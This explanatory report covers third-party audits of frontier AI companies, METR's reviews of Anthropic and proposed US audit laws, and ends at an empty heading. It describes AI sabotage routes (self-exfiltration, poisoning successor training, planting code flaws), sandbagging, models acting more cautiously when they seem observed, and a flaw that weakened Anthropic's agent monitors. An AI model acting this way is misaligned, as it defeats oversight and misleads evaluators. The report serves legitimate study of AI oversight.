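# Third-Party Audits of AI Models: Required or Voluntary, and What Human Auditors Can Check

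## What a third-party AI audit is

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body examines an AI model or the company that makes it, and reports whether the company's safety claims are true and whether the company follows the rules that apply to it. Outside audits are much older than AI. Accountants audit company books and laboratories test electrical goods because investors and shoppers cannot check these things themselves.

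Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make public claims about what their models can do and how they guard against misuse, but most of the evidence for those claims stays inside the company. Some of it should stay there, since a full description of a security system would help a thief. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude that publishing more evidence is not enough to verify these claims, and that someone independent has to see the private evidence and report on it. Their proposal is very detailed, but it is also advocacy. It came out alongside the launch of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits and was founded by a former OpenAI policy chief, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Several co-authors work for organisations that carry out assessments. The paper's definitions are useful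 regardless, and cover "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Several US laws instead count a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it.

An examination counts as an audit when it has an independent examiner, a subject, criteria and a reported conclusion. The examiner must not belong to the audited company, or auditee. The subject can be anything from one model to a whole firm. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own safety framework, the rules it has published for assessing and limiting severe risks. Without criteria, an examiner can describe a model but cannot say whether it passes. Weak criteria are almost as bad as none. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor who confirms that a company "thought about safety" has confirmed very little. If the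 examiner doesn't report a conclusion, the examination is private advice to the company rather than an audit.

The audit gives readers of that conclusion assurance, meaning a degree of justified confidence in something they cannot check for themselves. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls the process "evidence-laundering" because the auditor takes in private facts and gives a public answer without revealing them. Buck doesn't mean the term as an insult, but it does point to a weakness, since the facts that would expose a bad audit are often among those kept private.

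### Audits, tests and certificates

Suppose a developer states that its model weights are protected from theft. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards. Outsiders could respond to that statement in several ways, only some of which are audits. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-rights non-profit, Bogen (2025) warns that people use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably and then expect different things from the same exercise.

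An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An auditor may use the resulting measurement as one piece of evidence, but outsiders often run evaluations for purposes other than an audit. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists adding expertise or staff to a developer's own testing as one use of outside assessors. That has little to do with checking the developer's claims.

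Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave or to find a weakness in it. Bogen says that discovering unforeseen harms takes a broad group of testers who are free to test as they choose, while measuring how well a particular safeguard holds up takes specialists who follow a protocol. Penetration testing is an older version from computer security, in which a company hires experts to attack its network. It is the most direct test available for the weights claim, because the testers can try to steal the weights. If they fail, the company knows that these people did not get in during the time they had and by the routes they tried, but somebody still has to judge how far that supports the general claim.

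Buck describes this as the difference between generating facts and analysing evidence, sees little reason for one organisation to do both, and finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* combines them. The paper partly addresses this objection by proposing a lead auditor who would take responsibility for the conclusion and hire specialists in areas such as biosafety or network security to produce the facts.

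Certification is a declaration that something meets a fixed standard. An audit may lead to a certificate or to a list of failings and recommendations. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sorts recent US proposals along these lines. Some call for independent audits of particular uses of AI, some for approved bodies that would certify models against specific claims, and some for a government body that would assess systems before release.

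Government testing differs from a third-party audit in who does the work and on what authority. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues would still leave most auditing to private bodies under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, that models change faster than agencies do, and that a state that writes the rules, enforces them and performs every inspection holds a lot of power. They concede that private audits would become perfunctory without supervision. California has so far given the state a larger role. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies verify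 what they disclose.

### Model, product and company

An auditor who examines only the model can say almost nothing about theft, beyond checking whether the model's answers reveal how it was built. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a tester who can see log-probabilities (the model's odds for each possible next word) may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. That would leak trade secrets, but it would reveal far less than a copy of the weights.

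A product is the model together with the software around it, such as log-ins, content filters, usage limits and any tools the model may operate. An auditor of the product would test whether strangers can get past the log-in and whether the company notices a customer who sends suspicious traffic. The product could do very well on these tests while the model's weights sit in a badly guarded storage system. To find that out, the auditor has to examine the company, checking where it keeps each copy of the weights, who can open it, how the company protects the computers used for training, what it does after a break-in, and whether staff follow the written rules when they are in a hurry. Some copies may be in a customer's data centre. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

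They call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error", which means treating a verdict on a part as a verdict on the whole. Developers run many models at once, so an auditor can pass the best-behaved one and miss a riskier version that only employees use. An audited product can also change within days, when the company switches on a new tool or loosens a filter. Even parts that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat window may still contribute to the same harm once other software links its actions into a long chain.

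From this they argue that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit, examining its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. The argument is persuasive for a claim about theft, but less so for narrow technical questions. A tester can investigate whether a model can write a working cyberattack by testing the model itself, and reviewing the company's governance would add little to the answer.

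### What access lets an auditor conclude

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. If a tester extracts working attack code, the model is able to write it, but a failed attempt is inconclusive because the model may lack the ability, the tester may have prompted it badly, or a safety filter may have blocked the attempt. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by switching off filters, supplying a version of the model without trained refusals, and showing the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering.

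White-box access gives an auditor the model's weights, its activations (the signals inside the network as it runs) and usually the means to train it further. The auditor can then search for abilities that ordinary questions fail to bring out, or for signs that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues expect this deeper access to reduce false negatives, where a tester misses a dangerous ability, though no one can guarantee that it will eliminate them.

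Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access, but sources define it differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues treat a visible chain of thought as compatible with black-box access, while the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it under grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to the logs, prompts and records of a company that runs another firm's model without holding the model itself. Readers of an audit report therefore need a list of what the auditor saw, because they can't work it out from the term "grey-box access" alone.

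None of this helps much in checking the weights claim, because an auditor with full white-box access can read every weight without learning who else can. Internal documents are more useful because they allow the auditor to compare a rule with a record. If the policy permits ten people to open the store of weights and the access log shows forty names, the auditor has a finding. Other useful records include incident reports, minutes of decisions and the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. Internal documents are limited as evidence because the auditee wrote them.

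Staff interviews help with that, because employees can explain how a procedure works day to day, who is responsible for it, and what pressures people were under when they wrote a document. Auditors can learn still more by working inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in March 2026 in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single software setting caused the system to mislabel an agent's traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester working outside the company would probably not have found it.

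Giving auditors access creates a security risk. For example, each auditor who can reach a model's weights gives a thief another way to try to steal them. This is one reason to have auditors work on site, on the company's machines and sometimes under escort, as bank and nuclear inspectors do.

Companies may also refuse access. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do, because otherwise the worst performers benefit from refusing. Buck points to a drawback of this policy. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers, at first gave Google a poor security score because Google had disclosed little about its security, and some Google DeepMind staff trusted the scores less as a result. An auditor could avoid part of this problem by reporting the refusal separately from a best estimate of the company's performance.

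### The AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same claim can thus deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much. A level grades confidence in the auditor's conclusion, and says nothing about how safe the company is. An auditor could report at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues have a separate scale, AL1 to AL3, for the access given to evaluators.)

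| Level | Access | Scope | Taken on trust | Feasible? (as judged in January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | One system, over a few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says, including that its documents match its practice | Yes; early pilots done |
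| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents and decision records; interviews across departments | One or more systems and company practices more broadly, over months at least | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Expected by early to mid-2026, given investment in methods and in protecting secrets |
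| AAL-3, high assurance | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The whole company, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet; possibly early 2027 with prompt investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and inspections at short notice | The whole company, continuously | Very little: chiefly that nobody has an unknown way around well-studied cryptography | Not yet; possibly late 2027 with prompt investment |

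The main dividing line on the scale is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, an auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but will probably miss deliberate deception. For the weights claim, an AAL-1 auditor could report finding no glaring gap between the security policy and the documents supplied. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the controls worked in the places sampled. An AAL-3 auditor could demand to see any store of weights in the company. AAL-4 borrows its standard from arms-control inspection, so the auditor would assume the company is hiding a copy and look for it.

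The authors call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They admit that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards, because the examiner relies so heavily on what the company says. Their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels.

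The dates in the table are forecasts, and two audits in 2026 did not fit the scale neatly. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic, and METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in the summer. Both audits gave outsiders a closer view of some internal systems than AAL-1 provides for, but they covered a narrow range of activity and did not last the months that AAL-2 requires. Because the scale combines access, time and scope into one number, it is poorly suited to classifying short audits with deep access.

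### Compulsory in what sense?

The debate over these audits concerns what human auditors can establish about AI systems and whether the law should require companies to undergo audits.

How well an auditor can check a claim depends a good deal on the claim. Checking that weights are safe from theft is mostly conventional security work, with known methods and people trained in them. Claims about how a model will behave are harder to check. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Krywko's *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) adds that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

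Debates over mandatory audits are often confused because "mandatory" can refer to four different things. One is having an audit at all. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois statute SB 315 as the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so no developer has yet had to hire an auditor under it. Requiring an audit achieves little if the audit's scope is too narrow. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT judges it too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

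If a law only requires an audit, a company that gets a bad report has still complied. A law can instead require a company to meet a standard before it may sell its product. The European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" uses such as decisions on loans or medical care. Fortune describes the "conformity assessment" that these systems must undergo before they go on the market. The Act does not require an outside assessor in every case.

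Publishing an audit's results is a separate obligation from being audited, since an auditor might otherwise report only to the board or a regulator. It also differs from existing disclosure rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, which contain the company's promises rather than an auditor's findings. The law firm Akerman observes that neither state yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their frameworks.

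The fourth possibility is to regulate auditors but let developers choose whether to hire one. California law takes this approach with independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are AI auditors that the state has designated as having demonstrated expertise.

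## How AI companies work with outside auditors voluntarily

In a voluntary audit, the developer chooses the auditor, the subject and the date, and can choose not to invite anyone. The Frontier Model Forum treats this freedom as normal. It says outside assessors can confirm a developer's own work, test a safety claim by different methods or supply missing expertise, but that they complement internal safety teams rather than replace them. The Forum expects outsiders to be most useful when a model is close to a dangerous capability, and thinks a narrower check may be enough for a model far from one.

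That is a sensible way to ration auditors, since the Forum also says few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. But the developer's own tests usually determine how close a model appears to be, so a developer that underestimates its model will also see less reason to bring in outside auditors.

### From the contract to the published report

The company and the auditor then agree on payment, confidentiality, access and control over publication. Outsiders rarely learn the terms, but three METR reviewers disclosed theirs in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They wrote that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem for readers, because they can't tell how many other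 reviews a company has blocked.

The company also decides what the auditor sees and for how long. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and call their review "relatively lightweight". More documents would not necessarily have helped. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

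Companies have some reason to be careful about giving auditors access, because an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

How much an auditor decides during testing depends on the job. An auditor confirming the developer's results works within the developer's framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may re-run tests, check whether the tests measure the right thing (a biology test might measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon), or trace the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion. Re-running tests can expose mistakes in the original set-up, but the auditor may need a near-identical version of the model and full records of the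 procedure, which are often hard to get. Tracing the reasoning is easier to arrange, but the documents describe how designers intend a safeguard to work, and the safeguard may work differently under stress.

Auditors who bring their own tests avoid the developer's blind spots, but a model's behaviour can depend on who seems to be asking. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their visible reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder for testers to spot.

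Before the auditor publishes its report, the company reads a draft. The company can correct errors and point out confidential information, but the auditor decides what to change. Outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a concession, so it helps if the auditor publishes a record of the changes. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the original report and then a revised version, and described in an appendix how its two reviews differed. METR (2026) did the same in May for a section of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automated research.

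Redaction is the last step, and the company usually makes the final decision about what to remove. Readers need to know what kind of material is missing and whether it matters. Sato, of METR, listed what was removed from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of this affected METR's conclusions. After publication, the company is free to ignore the report's recommendations.

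### METR's review of the sabotage risk report

One engagement, METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, is documented well enough to follow from start to finish. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic produced the report as practice for obligations its own safety framework might later impose. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels.

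Anthropic's argument covered nine routes to disaster. A model might, for example, plant flaws in code to help a later model, poison the training data of its successors, copy itself out of the company, or distort decisions inside a major government. Anthropic made three general claims that counted against all nine routes: Claude Opus 4, the main model in question, was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one interaction to the next.

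METR read the unredacted report, a draft of a critical review by another Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. It also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's verdict would depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. Some answers prompted METR to ask how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what had happened to a "deceptive AI persona" seen in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic replied partly in writing and partly in calls with staff.

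METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and with its conclusions about each of the nine routes. It only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning and had no stable dangerous goals. Its main objection was that the model could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without needing to write it out, so Anthropic's tests might miss it. METR thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

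METR also disputed some smaller steps in the argument. Anthropic had said that the model was easy to trick with malicious prompts, and took this as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak. METR replied that such a model might do so to mislead researchers about longer-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

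Anthropic changed its report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 and 9. Those totals are only a rough guide, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic had fixed others that METR raised in conversation.

There was a lot that METR could not check. All the non-public evidence came from Anthropic, and METR collected no new test results for the review, although it drew on its earlier measurements of how long a task Claude models can complete. It also had to trust that the sample data were representative and that Anthropic's checklist answers were true. METR could not publish those answers, so the public has to rely on METR's account of them.

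METR compared the redacted report with the full one and judged the redactions small and justified. It considered only two material to its assessment. One covered an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. The other covered some details of how the updated Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR based its verdict about Opus 4.1 on those details, so the second redaction matters to anyone relying on that verdict.

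### What other assessors get

Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as any paying user. Some, mainly at government institutes, had seen internal documents or a model's chain of thought, but access to model internals was very rare. System cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, often left out the evaluators' methods and sometimes their names.

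Reporting has since improved where METR is involved, though unevenly. METR published its own summaries of pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. But for the May review, Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out, as it had done for the redactions in 2025.

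The survey found benchmarks of doubtful quality, adversarial testing that depended on the tester's skill, and few published accounts of the threats a test was meant to address. Common standards barely existed, and audits were usually done under one-off confidential contracts. This had not changed much by the autumn of 2026. For example, METR reviewed two sections of the same Anthropic risk report within about two weeks of each other, but it gave one a light reading based on a single document and used extensive internal data for the other.

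Each assessment in the survey covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without inviting the assessor back. Anthropic has invited METR back several times, though this is still some way from continuous monitoring. The survey also found that assessors concentrated on models and rarely examined safeguards or a company's safety culture. But in 2026 outside testers began to examine the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found weaknesses in both.

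A handful of developers took part in voluntary audits, and evaluators needed their goodwill to get access and sometimes funding, which limited the evaluators' independence. Funding is now a smaller worry, at least for METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Even with that money, METR still needs goodwill from AI companies to work inside them.

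### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed that each frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company, and committed Anthropic to doing so even if the others did not. Krywko reports that the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and a right to publish what they found. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Amodei says the evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks.

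Chiodo called this view of what was needed "extremely naive", arguing that evaluators who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will almost become friends with the staff, and that people find it hard to criticise friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

The objection is serious, but it is hard to reconcile with Chiodo's other point, that auditors need people more than documents. It is difficult to learn how a company really works without spending time with its staff. Rotating the evaluators would reduce the danger, but the new ones wouldn't know the systems.

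Some of METR's familiarity with AI companies predates the desk arrangement. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, and that METR has too few people for the task. METR also has less authority than a bank supervisor, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

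Redaction caused a separate dispute. Amodei reserved Anthropic's right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but ruled out removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo argued that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has already "lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei's limit is weak because "proprietary" could cover most of what an AI company knows about its own models.

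Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR's access had begun. It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has six people, with company equipment and workspace.

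According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave up any veto over publication and may require redactions only within narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without revealing the redacted information. These terms are a clear improvement on the veto that Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under.

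### The first large test of the redaction limit

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

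METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. On an index of model capabilities, the estimated speedup was 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

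METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. METR disclosed this at the top of its report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also described Anthropic's rights as covering any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference.

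Amodei seems to have kept the promise about unfavourable findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Nobody outside the company could have made this comparison without access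 to the private report.

Edwards's prediction has also held up. Anthropic said it had aimed to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". A company would give that reason whether it was worried about a reckless race or protecting its lead, and an outsider cannot tell which motive applies.

The missing evidence matters more here than in the sabotage review because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and a second reader is most useful when the first is unsure. In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks that companies' current claims about losing control of AI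 are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, and that producing new evidence is more urgent than verifying them. On that view, METR's November work was valuable mainly for the facts it brought out, and the redactions removed much of that value.

### Companies outside the arrangement

Voluntary audits have led Anthropic to revise several risk reports and have put on record disagreements that the company could have kept private. These achievements depend heavily on one developer and one evaluator. In METR's list of updates for 2026, all the reviews and evaluations of named companies concern Anthropic or OpenAI.

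METR says that it has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. Its list of partners does not include Microsoft, xAI or the Emirati company G42, although all three have published safety policies. It also includes no Chinese developers. Some of these companies may use other evaluators. If a developer uses none, outsiders cannot require it to do so under a voluntary system, and developers have less reason to volunteer the more they have to hide.

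## The arguments over a federal audit requirement

A federal law could make reluctant developers take part in audits. The main proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Obernolte says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill concentrates oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models. Congress has not passed it, so it does not yet bind any company.

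### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and bigger companies would have more duties.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a third party every year to audit compliance with it |
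| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed auditor that reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

State laws such as the one in Illinois define "large" developers differently, as those with revenue above $500 million in a single year.

A third party audits the company each year, comparing its conduct with its published framework and reporting any material departures. The auditor gets access to whatever records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but the company can require the auditor to read documents on site and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

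A company could pass this audit every year by following a weak framework. The six-monthly assessment is meant to prevent that. An independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, would judge whether the safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons, crimes the AI commits on its own, or loss of control.

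This judgement would be very hard. METR needed a long exchange with Anthropic just to conclude that the risk from the company's models was low. An IVO would also have to estimate a model's benefits, which might include new medicines, and weigh them against a small chance of mass death.

The IVO would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company would have no formal chance to negotiate over a draft. The company would then have 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that is enough.

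The two audits have different consequences. A bad compliance audit could lead to fines of up to $1 million a day, because the bill makes following the framework a legal duty. The bill sets no separate penalty for a company that doesn't follow an IVO's recommendations, although regulators might be able to require some of them. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, a power that the newsletter Policy Gradients calls unique.

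Some developers of dangerous models could escape both audits. A company has to exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so one that had spent $10 billion but sold almost nothing would not need either audit. The under secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with less computing power, regulators could not extend the audits to it without a new law.

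### State laws and the bill's prospects

In return for national rules, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children, apply their general laws and regulate companies that use AI. New York City's audits of hiring tools seem safe because they apply to employers. California's voluntary scheme for approving auditors is probably safe too, because it imposes no obligations on developers. The Illinois audit requirement is more at risk, but the bill doesn't specify whether "new" means passed after the Act or additional to it.

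Overriding state law has been the most divisive part of federal AI policy. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year preemption of state laws in a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects than the draft, but its limits on state law have no expiry date.

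LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Congress has been slow to act on AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

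Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. That probably improves the prospects for some kind of AI law, but not necessarily for this one. Broadband Breakfast noted in June that working with Obernolte had put Trahan at odds with House Democratic leaders, who were preparing their own AI agenda. Those leaders will soon decide which bills the House votes on, and President Trump could veto any bill Congress passes.

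### What the administration offers instead

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the order's 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Three days later, they went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they had no plans to publish it.

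Secrecy makes sense for some tests, since a published list of questions about bioweapons would help people who want to make them. But if the whole framework is secret, outsiders can't tell what a model has passed. A secret framework also puts companies outside the meeting at a disadvantage. Semafor noted that they might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy.

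A second arrangement relies on private auditors. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed a White House accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the result self-regulation, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

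The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also agreed to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

As Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also doesn't define the qualifications or independence an assessor needs, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them. But the complaint is correct, and a company could satisfy the accord with a short review of a few policies.

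### What the companies and their trade group want

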